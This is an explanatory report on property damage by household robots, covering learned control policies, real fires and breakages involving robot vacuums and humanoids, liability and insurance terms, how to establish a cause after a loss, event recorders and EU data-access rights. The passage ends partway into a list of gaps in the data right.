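# Household Robots That Damage Property: Who Pays, and What Makers Should Prove Before Release

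## What learned household robots are and how they come to damage property

A household robot is a machine that does chores in a private home. Most in use are still robot vacuum cleaners, which mainly follow rules that engineers wrote. A newer kind has arms and hands and uses a learned policy, a program that engineers train on data to turn what the robot senses into movements. Companies advertise these robots for folding laundry, emptying dishwashers and tidying shelves. This work puts them near crockery, taps and electrical appliances, where they can break, flood or burn things without hurting anyone.

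When a household robot damages property, somebody has to pay for it. Before release, the maker should be able to show that the robot leaves alone the things nobody asked it to touch. Deciding who pays and showing that the robot is safe to release are both harder with a learned policy than with older machines, because of how the policy produces movements.

### From a camera image to a moving arm

Suppose the owner says "put the mug in the sink". The robot's cameras take a picture of the kitchen. Software cuts the picture into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. It also converts the words of the instruction and the current angles of the robot's joints into numbers. A large neural network, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), combines all these numbers and computes target positions for the arms and fingers over the next moment, often a second or less. Motor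 controllers carry out some or all of those movements, then the cameras take a new picture and the cycle repeats.

In symbols, the policy is a function π that takes an observation *o* and an instruction *ℓ* and returns an action *a*. Its behaviour depends on a set of parameters θ, often billions of numbers, which training has to find. In the most common method people first do the chore many times while controlling the robot themselves, and a computer records what the cameras showed and how the joints moved. Training then adjusts θ to make the network's output match the recordings as closely as possible:

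$$\min_\theta \sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i, \ell_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

Real systems use more elaborate versions of this sum, and some add practice by trial and error. Nothing in the sum refers to a vase. The only protection the method itself provides is that, if the people in the recordings steered around vases, the policy will tend to steer around similar vases in similar places.

Some makers now add a world model, a component that predicts how a scene will change after a movement. Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, says that adding one to a VLA fixes the VLA's weakness in learning physical rules. A robot that can predict that a glass will fall could in principle stop its arm in time. Counterpoint gives no figures on breakages, so it is unclear how much this helps in a kitchen.

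### Why nobody can list what it will do

An engineer can find the line in a simple machine's program that makes it stop, but a learned policy has no such line, and no established method turns its billions of parameters into a list of what the arm will do. Testing the robot in every possible kitchen isn't feasible either. Twenty objects on a worktop, each in one of ten places, allow 10²⁰ arrangements. At one test per second, trying them all would take about three trillion years, and changes in lighting would require still more tests.

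Small errors can also grow. Suppose that in familiar scenes the policy makes a wrong move with probability ε at each step of a chore that takes *T* steps. If wrong moves didn't affect later steps, the expected number would be ε*T*. In the worst case, though, the first wrong move puts the robot in a situation that no recording covered, and every later step may go wrong as well. The chance of making that first wrong move is at most ε*T*, and up to *T* steps can then fail, so the expected number can approach ε*T*². If ε is one in 100,000 and the chore takes 1,000 steps, the expected number rises from 0.01 to as many as 10. Makers reduce the effect by giving the policy recordings of people recovering from mistakes.

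None of this makes the robot's behaviour random. Makers can cap speed and grip force in ordinary code beneath the policy, and they can run repeated trials to estimate how often something goes wrong. That estimate applies only to the software version tested. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025), the launch announcement for a humanoid discussed below, promises owners that the robot's abilities will grow with every software update. After an update, the owner may have a different policy from the one the maker tested.

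A conventional robot vacuum cleaner works differently. It measures distances with a laser or a camera, builds a map of the floor, marks each patch as free or blocked, and drives across the free ones in rows. If the bumper touches something, the machine stops, backs up and turns. If a sensor underneath detects a drop, it retreats from the stairs. Anyone with the program can work out what happens when the bumper meets a chair leg, in any home. (Many newer vacuums use a trained network to recognise cables or shoes, but a written rule typically still decides what the wheels do about them.)

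Even a vacuum that follows predictable rules perfectly can drag a cable and bring down a lamp. But it stays on the floor, while NEO can lift over 150 pounds (68 kg) and carry 55 pounds (25 kg), according to Jang and colleagues. Losses from vacuums are therefore evidence about robots like NEO only by analogy. We can learn a good deal from these losses about batteries, cables and how companies treat complaints, but much less about what a learned policy will do with an arm.

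### Remote operators

A person sometimes controls a "learned" robot from a distance, which is called teleoperation. The operator typically wears a virtual-reality headset, watches through the robot's cameras, and moves the robot's arms by moving their own. Teleoperation gets chores done that the policy can't yet manage, and it produces recordings for further training.

1X, the Norwegian-American company behind NEO, openly offers remote human help. The owner can book a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through a chore it can't do on its own. Merritt (2026) reports in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that NEO did none of its tasks autonomously when a Wall Street Journal reporter tried it, and that vacuuming and cleaning the bathroom need a 1X employee in a headset. In July 2026, 1X showed a video of NEO's new hands, which have finger sensors that can detect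 a grape starting to slip. Citing Wired, 钟 (2026) reported in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers had preprogrammed some of the movements in the video or steered them live. So an onlooker, or a claims handler with a video of an accident, can't tell from the movement alone whether a learned policy, a script or a person produced it.

### What is on sale in late 2026

NEO is the clearest example of a learned robot offered to ordinary households. 1X opened orders on October 28, 2025, at $20,000 for early access with delivery in 2026, or $499 a month for a subscription that ships later. In *NEO Factory* (April 30, 2026), 1X reported that it took orders for 10,000 robots in five days. It also said that some buyers would wait beyond 2026, and that the robots then leaving the California factory were going first to its own team for development and testing in homes.

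It is unclear whether any paying customer has one yet. In *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, published in July, Mielnik (2026) expected NEO to be in American homes at the end of the year, with operators in control at first. In October, a headline in the Russian technology magazine Computerra announced that humanoids had finally arrived in apartments, but with one "awkward nuance" (Компьютерра, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом*, 2026). According to the article, NEO was already on sale but worked under an operator in a headset. As of early December 2026, however, there seems to be no public report of a customer delivery.

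NEO's rivals are no further along in reaching homes. The American company Figure has shown a robot washing dishes using its own learned model, which 钟 rates as clearly ahead of NEO in autonomy. But Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025, according to data from the research firm Omdia published by Fortune (2026). UBTECH, a Chinese maker that sells mostly to factories, has started a home brand for companionship, education and entertainment.

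Estimates of total humanoid robot shipments vary widely. For the first half of 2026, the research firm Smart Analytics Global put worldwide shipments at about 19,100, as GDN Online reported. Counterpoint counted more than 22,000. IDC, another research firm, counted nearly 25,000, according to 凤凰网's *今年上半年全球人形机器人出货近2.5万台同比增长432.1%，中国独占1.9万台* (2026). Chinese industry bodies give much higher figures. One alliance claims that Chinese vendors alone shipped over 30,000, according to ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026), and a report presented in Beijing in August puts China's shipments at more than 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total.

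*China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) notes that the Beijing report did not disclose its counting method, so the reason for the gap is partly guesswork. Confusion between robots built, shipped and sold explains little of it. The Chinese maker Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, a spread of about 10 percent. The two market leaders, AgiBot and Unitree, don't account for the gap either. Counterpoint credits them with roughly 16,700 robots combined, which would leave more than 23,000 for other Chinese companies, but its third-placed maker shipped only about 1,100. The most likely explanation is that the Beijing report used a looser definition of "humanoid". IDC (2026) already treats robots on wheels as a humanoid category, and small companion robots are another borderline case.

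For damage in homes, where the robots went matters more than how many were shipped. In Counterpoint's breakdown, entertainment, research and the production of training data took over 60 percent of shipments, service and guidance about 19 percent, manufacturing 13 percent and warehousing 5 percent, leaving less than 3 percent for everything else. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* reports that Smart Analytics Global divides the market differently, with over 70 percent in industrial and commercial use, but that also leaves little for households. IDC saw the first real shipments to consumers in China, but these were small, cheap models for children's education and companionship, which are unlikely to be used near a tap.

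Insurers like to measure experience in robot-years, where one robot-year is one robot in use for one year. Learned robots with strong arms have probably built up very few robot-years in private homes, and most recorded losses come from simpler machines.

### Five ways to a loss

When a robot has damaged something, the cause will usually be one or more of these:

- Hardware fault: a physical part fails. A tendon in the hand snaps, or a battery cell overheats. NEO's battery stores 842 watt-hours, on the order of fifty phone batteries.
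- Learned action: the parts work as built, and the policy's own output moves the robot into the loss, for example by swinging an elbow through a row of glasses.
- Remote operator: a person controlling the robot misjudges a movement, or a slow connection delays the command to stop.
- Household set-up: the home or its owner creates the danger, with a vase on the edge of a shelf, say, or an instruction that leaves out something important.
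- Intrusion: someone without permission takes control of the robot or changes its software. One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums, according to a headline that Fortune ran alongside Merritt's article. That is evidence by analogy, but NEO also has cameras and an internet connection, and it has hands.

Damage can have more than one cause. If a robot's elbow hits a vase that the owner left on the edge, both its learned policy and the set-up are causes, and the maker and the owner will probably disagree about how much each contributed.

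### Three losses, and the words for them

Three invented losses will serve as examples from here on.

In the first, a robot clearing the table knocks over and breaks the owner's $200 vase. The contact is a collision, which means any unwanted contact, whether or not something moves. It also causes a disturbance, which is a lasting change in the position of an object that the task did not require the robot to move (a later section gives the formal measure). The break is property damage, which is a loss of value in a thing. If the vase had only slid a few inches, there would have been a disturbance but no property damage.

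In the second case, the robot rinses a pan while the owner is out and leaves the tap running. Water leaks through the floor and does $6,000 of damage to a neighbour's ceiling, which can happen without the robot bumping into anything. Leaving the robot to work alone is a realistic use, since Jang and colleagues invite owners to schedule chores and come back to a cleaner home.

The third is a fire that starts in the robot and costs $760,000, or 38 times the price of a NEO. The next section covers real fires.

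Who pays depends first on liability, the legal duty to compensate for a loss. Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care, so the neighbour might argue that the owner should not have left the robot alone with a running tap. Strict liability does not depend on carelessness, but for products it still requires a defect, a legal finding that the product is less safe than the law requires. The law also distinguishes the product from other property, meaning the things the product damages. The vase, the ceiling and the burnt house are other property, while the robot that burnt with the house counts as the product.

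First-party insurance covers the policyholder's own loss, such as fire damage to the owner's house. Liability insurance covers what the policyholder owes to others, such as the cost of repairing a neighbour's ceiling. An insurer that has paid a claim can often use subrogation, its right to pursue whoever caused the loss, so a fire may lead to a dispute between the owner's insurer and the robot's maker. An exclusion is a policy term that removes a kind of loss from cover, and it can leave the owner paying for damage that the policy seemed to cover. Before any sale, the maker should prepare a safety case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for a stated use.

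## Recorded incidents with consumer robots

Fires are the best-documented losses from household robots, because fire departments investigate them and publish the results. The fires below all involved robot vacuum cleaners, so they apply to learned policies only by analogy. Robots with arms have reportedly broken things too, but those accounts come from a lawsuit, news reports and one owner's talk, and they leave many questions unanswered.

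### Two heater fires in Tokyo

In February 2019, the Tokyo Fire Department warned in *電気ストーブ × ロボット掃除機の火災にご注意！* that robot vacuums can start fires by pushing electric heaters into flammable objects. It had recorded two such fires in three months.

The first incident happened in December 2018 in a two-floor apartment. The resident was downstairs when the fire alarm went off, and went back up to the living room to find a fire burning and an electric heater touching the sofa. The heater had earlier stood 50 cm (20 inches) from the sofa, and a robot vacuum had been running in the room. The fire damaged furniture and other contents but hurt nobody.

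The second fire, in February 2019, happened while nobody was home. The resident had left an electric heater under a desk and a robot vacuum set to run on a timer. The heater moved, and the fire burned 20 square metres (215 square feet) of the apartment. A person who worked nearby saw smoke coming from a window.

The department then tried to reproduce what had happened. It put an electric heater on a wooden floor like the one at the scene, ran a robot vacuum from the same manufacturer, and saw three effects:

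- The robot pushed the heater across the floor.
- Depending on where the robot made contact, the heater turned as it moved, so that things beside or behind it could also catch fire.
- The robot caught the heater's power cord as it drove and dragged the heater along.

These vacuums are supposed to turn round when they touch something. The department didn't explain why that failed to protect the heater, but the heater may have slid too easily to trigger the bumper switch, which closes only when pressed hard enough. A 2 kg heater on a smooth floor, with a friction coefficient of 0.25, starts to slide at about 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. If the switch needs more force than that, the robot keeps pushing without detecting a collision. A more sensitive bumper would help, but the robot could still nudge the heater a little at each touch, and it may touch the same object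 many times while it covers a room.

The damage came from where the heater ended up after a gentle push, not from the push itself. Caps on speed and grip force do little to prevent this kind of loss in robots with arms, because a robot can carefully slide a toaster under a curtain while staying within every force limit.

The department's advice was to unplug electric heaters before letting a robot vacuum run by itself.

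### The heat gun in Kailua

A house in Kailua, Hawaii, caught fire on April 22, 2024. According to the Honolulu Fire Department's *Cause of Residential Building Fire in Kailua Was Accidental* (2024), a robot vacuum had knocked a heat gun to the floor, and the fall had switched it on. (A heat gun blows very hot air, for jobs such as stripping paint.) The department estimated the damage at $700,000 to the building and $60,000 to the contents. The figure for the invented fire in the previous section comes from this estimate.

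The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *HFD says Kailua home fire accidental, linked to robot vacuum* reports that the emergency call came at 1:04 p.m. and the first crew arrived four minutes later to find smoke coming from the house. Ten units with about 38 personnel brought the fire under control at 1:57 and put it out at 2:06. Nobody was home.

In Tokyo the residents had left heaters where a robot could reach them, and most people know that a heater can start a fire. The Kailua fire was harder to foresee because the tool was off until it fell. Unplugging it would have prevented the fire, but few owners would think to clear away a switched-off tool before vacuuming. A robot that has to judge which objects are dangerous to bump would have the same difficulty, since the danger depended on whether the fall would turn the tool on.

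The official finding is only a few sentences long and doesn't name the vacuum's maker or explain how the investigator ruled out other causes. It is therefore good evidence that this can happen, but weaker evidence about any particular machine.

### Fires that start in the battery

Other robot vacuums have caught fire without knocking anything over. In August 2023 Anker Japan, which imports Eufy vacuums, began recalling certain models and replacement batteries sold from April that year, and it later widened the recall to 11,725 units. Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI, 2025), in *消費生活用製品の重大製品事故に係る公表について*, reported 24 fires among them: ten in the fiscal year that began in April 2023, twelve in the next and two in the third. One of those two was on August 6, 2025, when a resident of Akita prefecture heard a fire alarm and found the vacuum and things around it burning.

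METI suspected a battery fault in the Akita fire, although the investigation was still open. It had said the same of a Tokyo fire on July 10, 2024, described in its August 2024 notice. The vacuum in the Tokyo fire was charging when its owner heard a strange noise.

Neither different driving rules nor a tidier floor would have stopped a vacuum from burning on its charger. The remedy was a new battery, but many owners never claimed one. By September 2025, Anker had recovered 72.6 percent of the units, up from 70.2 percent 13 months earlier, leaving about 3,200 unaccounted for.

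This evidence applies to robots with learned software better than the evidence from driving does, because a lithium-ion cell can overheat in much the same way whatever software the robot runs. NEO's battery stores roughly ten times as much energy as a typical vacuum's.

### Floors and gardens

Pet owners often complain of floors soiled by robot vacuums. In 2016 an American owner described online how a Roomba had driven through dog mess at night and spread it around the house, and the account circulated widely. In 2021 iRobot, the Roomba's maker, released a model with a camera and a network trained to recognise pet waste, and promised to replace the robot if it failed to avoid any. The promise did not cover damage to other property, such as carpet, which usually costs more to clean than the robot.

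If that network fails to recognise the mess, a trained component has contributed to the loss, so this is a partial exception among the vacuum cases.

The OECD's *Hacker Exploits Security Flaws in Yarbo Robot Lawnmowers* (2026) describes how the security researcher Andreas Makris took control of Yarbo mowers from Germany and nearly ran over an editor of the technology publication The Verge in the United States. Makris was demonstrating a weakness and caused no property loss, but someone with worse intentions could presumably have driven the same machine through a flower bed or into a parked car. Everyday mower damage, such as a shredded hose or toy, is probably known only to the owner and the shop.

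### Robots with arms

The closest recorded case to the broken vase in the previous section comes from Vienna. Emily Kate Genatowski, a doctoral candidate at the University of Vienna, spent a year living with a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid about 1.3 metres tall. *Convivir durante un año con un robot humanoide implica algunas «cuestiones prácticas»* (Alvy, 2026) summarises her talk about the year. The robot could detect obstacles, but it also gestured, and over the year many cups and vases broke, along with all of her wine glasses. When she tried to add the robot to her insurance policy, the company thought the call was a prank. The robot also helped with simple tasks in a friend's café, reportedly quite well.

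*Presenting… Emily Genatowski* (2026), in the university's magazine Rudolphina, independently confirms the arrangement, describing the apartment as an experiment in living with a robot, but mentions no damage. Genatowski also has a commercial interest in the subject. *Who Pays When the Robot Breaks a Window?*, in The Recursive, reports that she founded a company whose system divides the blame for an accident among the developer, the manufacturer, the owner and even the mobile network. Her commercial interest is a reason to want exact figures, although it is unsurprising that a gesturing robot would break wine glasses. It is unclear whether the gestures came from a learned policy or a stored script.

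A host on the rental site Airbnb is suing The Bot Company, a San Francisco start-up developing a robot for household chores, over an 11-night stay in April 2026. According to The Next Web's *Kyle Vogt's Bot Company is being sued* (2026), the guests said they were remote workers from Thailand. The host's doorbell camera recorded more than 30 people coming and going, and he overheard some of them mention their "shifts". He followed a bundle of wires into the house and found a six-foot robot. He says he later found a 70-year-old family table scratched and water-marked, a bathroom tile chipped, a mug handle glued back on, and a set of pottery missing.

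Tom's Hardware's *A robot startup is wreaking havoc on short-term rentals in San Francisco* adds a damaged dishwasher to the list and reports a claim of $12,383.50, including lost income. At least 12 other hosts had left poor reviews for three of the same guests. One of them reported a cracked refrigerator exterior, black streaks on the walls, broken glass in the trash and a whiteboard message that read "Sorry :( Did my best!" Airbnb rejected that host's claim. The company had not responded by publication.

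Nobody outside the company can yet say how much of this the robot did, though a court may establish more. Thirty people working in shifts could have scratched the table themselves, and even if the robot did it, an operator may have been steering. The host also says that everything had been put back in a new place, with the silverware in another drawer or even another room. If the robot moved those things while doing something else, they are disturbances without property damage. If its task was to put the silverware away and it used the wrong drawer, it did the task badly, which is a different failure and needs a different test.

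Laboratories have had more violent cases. In the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Malfunction Causes Equipment Damage and Safety Scare During Testing* (2025), a Unitree H1, a larger humanoid, thrashed while hanging from a crane. It brought the crane down, damaged equipment and narrowly missed the technicians. In another test, recorded in the OECD's *Unitree H1 Malfunction* (2025), the computer controlling the robot was knocked over, and staff had to cut all power to stop the movement. The entry attributes the malfunction to badly tuned algorithms for rebalancing the robot.

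Hanging a robot up may make that kind of failure more likely. A balance controller is designed for a floor that pushes back when a leg moves. With the feet in the air, nothing pushes back, so the controller may make larger and larger corrections. This behavior would be learned if engineers trained the controller in simulation, as they often do, but a hand-written controller could behave the same way. A robot in a home can therefore become dangerous when someone lifts it or when it topples onto a bed.

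Landymore (2026) reported in *This Has to Be the Most Amazing Robot Death We've Ever Seen* that in August 2026 a Chinese robot training for a competition ran into a wall, fell on its back and threw out a shower of sparks. The main loss was probably the robot itself. In a living room, sparks next to a rug could quickly damage other property.

More homes are now exposed to such machines, mostly through hired cleaning. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* reported in August 2026 that Tau Robotics was offering San Francisco residents a humanoid cleaner for $30 an hour, in a pilot open to 1,000 households. The robots vacuum, wipe kitchen counters and take out the trash. *Present-Day Developments* (De La Cruz, 2026) reported that one customer was satisfied with the work, but that a person was still controlling the robot remotely. In October, *Can a humanoid robot clean your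 house?* (Frandino, 2026) described a company's bet that humanoids can cope with cluttered homes where earlier machines struggled. None of these reports is evidence of damage. If a remotely controlled cleaner does break a lamp, the incident will be better evidence about the operator and the connection than about a learned policy.

### The cases sorted by cause

The table sorts incidents by the five causes from the previous section. None of the five covers a written rule that works as designed but still causes a loss, so the vacuum fires are listed under household set-up, even though a better rule might have prevented them.

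| Case | Loss | Most likely cause | Learned policy involved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, December 2018 | Furniture and contents | Household set-up | Almost certainly not |
| Tokyo, February 2019 | 20 m² of an apartment | Household set-up | Almost certainly not |
| Kailua, April 2024 | $760,000 | Household set-up | Probably not |
| Eufy batteries, Japan, 2023–2025 | 24 fires | Hardware fault (suspected) | No |
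| Vacuums and pet mess | Carpets and floors | Household set-up | No, though some models use a trained network to recognise mess |
| Yarbo mowers, 2026 | Near miss | Intrusion | No, an outsider was in control |
| Unitree H1 tests, 2025 | Crane, equipment, computer | Learned action, if engineers trained the balance controller | Unclear |
| Competition robot, August 2026 | Mainly the robot | Unclear | Unclear |
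| Unitree G1, Vienna | Cups, vases, wine glasses | Learned action or a scripted gesture, plus household set-up | Unclear |
| The Bot Company, April 2026 (alleged) | Table, tile, dishwasher and more | Learned action, remote operator or the workers themselves | Unclear |

None of these cases is a confirmed example of a learned policy damaging property in a home. The clearest findings concern machines that don't learn how to move, and nobody has published a cause for the cases most likely to involve learning. This isn't evidence that learned robots are safe, because few of them have worked in homes and the public databases would miss most of what they broke.

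### What the public databases collect

In the United States, consumers can report dangerous products on SaferProducts.gov, which the Consumer Product Safety Commission set up in 2011. Doctors, fire departments and other public bodies can file reports too. The commission passes each report to the manufacturer, which can comment, and then normally publishes it without vouching for its accuracy. The law behind the site defines harm as injury, illness or death, or a risk of them. The site therefore covers robots that catch fire, even if nobody gets hurt, but usually not robots that break a vase or ruin a carpet.

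Japan requires manufacturers and importers to report serious product accidents, which METI and the Consumer Affairs Agency publish. The September 2025 notice that included the Akita fire listed 12 fires and one serious injury from a bicycle. In five of these 13 cases, the authorities had reprimanded the company for reporting late. The National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE) investigates the technical causes of product accidents and keeps a broader database, which includes less serious cases reported by companies, fire departments and consumer centres. NITE's database is therefore more likely to include a small fire or a scorched floor, but only if someone regards the event as a product accident and reports it.

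The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, has a wider definition. It accepts alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part, so a broken vase could count. However, its editors work mainly from published reports, and newspapers rarely cover such minor damage. The OECD runs a similar monitor, also based on news, with summaries that it labels as AI-generated and that need to be read with care. The summary of the second H1 case describes the robot as "unexpectedly" attacking an engineer, but then attributes the incident to the balance correction. Someone who counted cases from the headlines could classify a fault caused by a badly tuned controller as an assault.

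A broken $200 vase therefore tends to go unrecorded in all of these systems. The owner has little reason to report it anyway, because a claim takes much longer than the five minutes needed to sweep up, and many people will blame themselves for leaving the vase near the edge. Those who do complain will probably write to the maker, which may apologise, send a voucher and keep the complaint in its own files. Insurers can't supply the missing data yet because they have few claims of this kind to study.

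The Bot Company allegations show that whether a case becomes public can depend heavily on chance. A dozen hosts had complained in separate reviews, and at least one had claimed compensation and lost. The pattern emerged because one host happened to take out the trash, saw the wires and looked for other hosts.

### Why nobody can compute a damage rate

To know whether a robot is riskier than a vacuum, or than a clumsy flatmate, we would need the number of losses per hour of use. If a database contains *n* reported losses, the rate λ is

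$$\lambda = \frac{n}{rH}$$

where *H* is the total number of hours that the robots worked and *r* is the share of losses that people report. For household robots with arms, both *r* and *H* are unknown.

The number of reported breakages, *n*, is misleading on its own. Suppose brand A has ten reported breakages in 100,000 hours of use and brand B has two in 5,000 hours. B's robots then have four times as many reported breakages per hour. If B's customers are also half as likely as A's to report a breakage, B's robots actually break things eight times as often.

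The Eufy recall is a rare case that allows a rough estimate of the fire rate, because METI published the number of units and companies must report fires. The 24 fires happened over about 2.2 years. If all 11,725 units had stayed in use throughout, the total would be about 26,000 robot-years, or roughly one fire per thousand robot-years. If owners had stopped using the returned units almost at once and kept using the rest, the total would be nearer 7,000 robot-years and the rate more than three per thousand. The estimated rate varies more than threefold even with good records, and it applies only to a faulty batch of batteries.

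A robot-year is also too coarse a measure for learned robots, because one NEO might fold laundry for 20 minutes a day while another tidies the kitchen for five hours. Time under remote control has to be counted separately from time under the policy, or a careful operator will make the policy look safer than it is. The count also has to restart with each software update. Makers can record all of this automatically. A useful public report would list hours by chore, software version and whether an operator or the policy was in control, alongside every breakage that customers reported.

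## Finding the cause after something is broken

The cause is unclear in most of the recorded cases involving robots with arms, because nobody has published the records that would show whether a learned movement or an operator's mistake caused the damage. Some of those records may last only a few days, so what the owner does in the first hours can determine whether anyone finds the cause.

### What to do, in order

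Once the water is off and nothing is burning, the owner should stop the robot's chore, leave everything where it is, and take these steps:

1. Photograph the scene. Wide shots should show where the robot, the broken object and nearby furniture stood, and close-ups should show the robot's hands, any status lights, and details such as a plug in a drain.
2. Stop automatic updates. If the app has no setting for this, disconnecting the robot from Wi-Fi works too, although it also holds up any logs that the robot has not yet sent to the maker.
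3. Save logs and video. The owner should export whatever the app offers and ask the maker in writing to keep the rest, including the old software. Doorbell cameras, smart locks and water meters often have useful times.
4. Record the software version, with the date of the last update.
5. Ask whether a remote operator was in control. The maker should give the start and end of every session that day.
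6. Test the hardware. This comes last because moving a damaged hand can destroy the evidence, and each test adds new records that may overwrite old ones. After a fire, nobody should charge or open the robot before an investigator has seen it.

For a $200 vase, a few photographs, a screenshot of the version and one email are probably enough.

NEO gives its owner some evidence of remote control. According to Gadget Review's *This $20,000 Robot Lets Remote Operators Watch You Through Its Eyes*, 1X says rings around the robot's ears light up while an operator is in control. An indoor camera might record that light. The Jerusalem Post reports that owners can also use the app to decide when an operator may take over, or to block takeovers. Finding out what happened still requires a session record, because a screenshot of those settings shows only what the owner allowed.

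### What points to each cause

| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A joint stopped following commands before it touched anything; a snapped tendon or burnt cell | Commands and measured positions agree until contact, and the part passes a test |
| Learned action | The policy was in control and the arm moved as commanded | Records show that the commands came from a person or a fixed script |
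| Remote operator | A session was open and the harmful command came from the operator | No session was open, and the home router sent too little data for live video |
| Household set-up | Earlier images show the vase on the edge; the instruction left out something important | Earlier images show an ordinary room, and the instruction was clear |
| Intrusion | An unknown device logged in, or the software differs from the maker's copy | Complete access records list only known accounts, and the software is intact |

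For the hardware row, it matters when the arm's position began to differ from the command. Suppose the policy commands an elbow to bend to 40 degrees and it bends to 55. A motor or sensor probably failed if the difference appeared before the arm touched the shelf, but if it appeared afterwards, the shelf may simply have pushed the arm.

A remote operator who was connected when the robot broke something didn't necessarily cause the damage. The video may have arrived late, or the robot's software may have controlled the fingers while the operator chose the target. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) cites research on "moral crumple zones", where human operators take the blame for accidents they did not fully control. A fair record would label every command with its source and note the connection delay.

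### Why learned policies make this hard

Many recent robot control policies start from random numbers and refine them into a movement, so a robot may move differently when it sees the same scene again. To recompute exactly what it did, an engineer needs the saved images, the joint positions, the software version and those random numbers.

Without the random numbers, the engineer can still run the policy many times on the saved images and count how often the harmful movement appears. If its probability is *p*, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is

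$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If *p* is 1 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that the movement never appears in 100 runs, and it takes about 300 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it. A few demonstrations in which the robot behaves perfectly therefore don't rule it out as the cause. A robot that leaves the tap on once in 100 chores would do so three or four times a year if it did one chore a day.

After an update, tests on the owner's robot measure the new policy, and only the maker is likely to have the old one.

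The policy also doesn't record a reason for its action, and none of the numbers it computes represents a mistake such as forgetting the tap. Some newer models write a short plan before they move, but the movement can differ from the plan. A 2026 conference paper by Wu and colleagues, cited in *ReAP* (2026), is about checking whether the two match.

Finally, the maker usually holds the records. Winfield and colleagues imagine a care robot that fails to call for help after a fall, and conclude that the family would depend entirely on the manufacturer's goodwill to learn why. Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, is a real example from outside the home. According to the company's *Spot Privacy Notice*, owners can read the robot's performance metrics, but its service logs stay encrypted until the company's technicians examine them.

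### Event recorders

Large aircraft have carried flight recorders since 1958, and many cars now have simpler ones. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) proposes a draft standard for a robot equivalent. The recorder would receive data about sensors, commands, actual joint positions and decisions, but could not send anything back to influence the robot. When its storage filled up, it would overwrite the oldest records.

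A recorder with 256 gigabytes of storage that saves 4 megabytes of video and sensor data per second fills up in just under 18 hours of use. A robot that works five hours a day would start to overwrite the data from an accident within four days.

The draft would help find the cause of a broken vase only if the maker chose to record much more than it requires. Apart from times and administrative fields, everything in the operational records is optional, including camera images, joint positions and the reason for a decision. The robot's version number is optional too. The draft has no dedicated field for remote control, although makers could add one.

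The draft also protects each record with a checksum, a short number computed from the contents. It specifies a non-cryptographic kind, which would catch accidental corruption but not deliberate changes, because a person who altered a record could compute a new checksum to match. A household in dispute with the maker would also want a digital signature and preferably a copy that the maker doesn't control. The draft doesn't cover hardware, so it doesn't require a recorder to survive a fire.

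According to the 2020 paper, aviation investigators gather information to prevent the next accident, and the rules can bar its use in legal claims. People speak more openly when their answers can't be used against them. But a household mainly wants to know who should pay for the damage, and a maker that expects its logs to appear in court has a reason to record less. Requiring logs to contain a minimum set of information would reduce that incentive.

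### Detecting failures as they happen

Recent research concentrates more on spotting a failure during a chore than on replaying it afterwards. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a detector that adds little computation and needs no examples of failure. It measures how unusual the network's internal numbers are, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D(f)=\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

Here *f* is a list of numbers from the network's last layer, μ is the average list in familiar situations, and Σ describes how those numbers normally vary together. The detector also checks whether successive batches of planned movements are consistent, after allowing for speed. In tests on real and simulated robots, it often did better than methods that need much more computation.

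*SAFE* (2025) is designed to detect failures across many tasks, and *Guardian* (2025) uses models that interpret images and text. *ReAP* is designed to predict an action's risk before a failure becomes visible. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) checks the robot's sequence of movements for signs of failure.

If the robot saved these scores, an investigator could see when the policy started to perform poorly. But the detectors are mostly designed to catch failed tasks. A robot that washes the pan but knocks over a vase on the way has completed its task, so the detectors may not raise an alarm. An alarm also doesn't identify the cause, because a slipping tendon and an unfamiliar kitchen can both cause a task to fail.

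Companies are starting to sell monitoring as a way to settle claims. In *When A Hacked Robot Breaks Something, Which Policy Pays?* (Hinton, 2026), Yoav Levy, chief executive of Upstream, correctly says that a hack, faulty software and a wrong setting can all cause the same damage. He also says that finding the cause "requires continuous monitoring", which Upstream sells, but a good recorder inside the robot could settle many cases without it. Upstream's comparison across thousands of machines would be more useful for showing that other robots failed in the same way after an update. That comparison relies on data the machines already send, and Levy does not explain what happens when they send little.

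An owner who suspects an intrusion can also ask whether the maker has reported an actively exploited security weakness in that robot. Hinton reports that since September 11, 2026, manufacturers selling in the EU have had to give early warning of such weaknesses within 24 hours.

### The right to data in the European Union

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/2854* (2023), known as the Data Act, gives users of connected products a right to the data they generate. The company controlling the data must provide it free of charge, without undue delay, in a machine-readable form and at the same quality available to the company. LexBlog's *The EU Data Act's Access by Design Deadline* (2026) notes that this right has applied since September 12, 2025, including to older devices. Products placed on the market after September 12, 2026 must also be designed to let users retrieve data directly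 where relevant and technically feasible, according to Bundesnetzagentur's *Data access*, a German government guide.

The Data Act should cover joint positions, touch readings and their timestamps. Whether it covers camera images is less clear, because it excludes audiovisual content such as films. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions Data Act* (2026) says images should be included when a camera works as a sensor, as in a car's emergency braking system. A robot's cameras fit that description well, but the guidance isn't binding.

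The right has several gaps:

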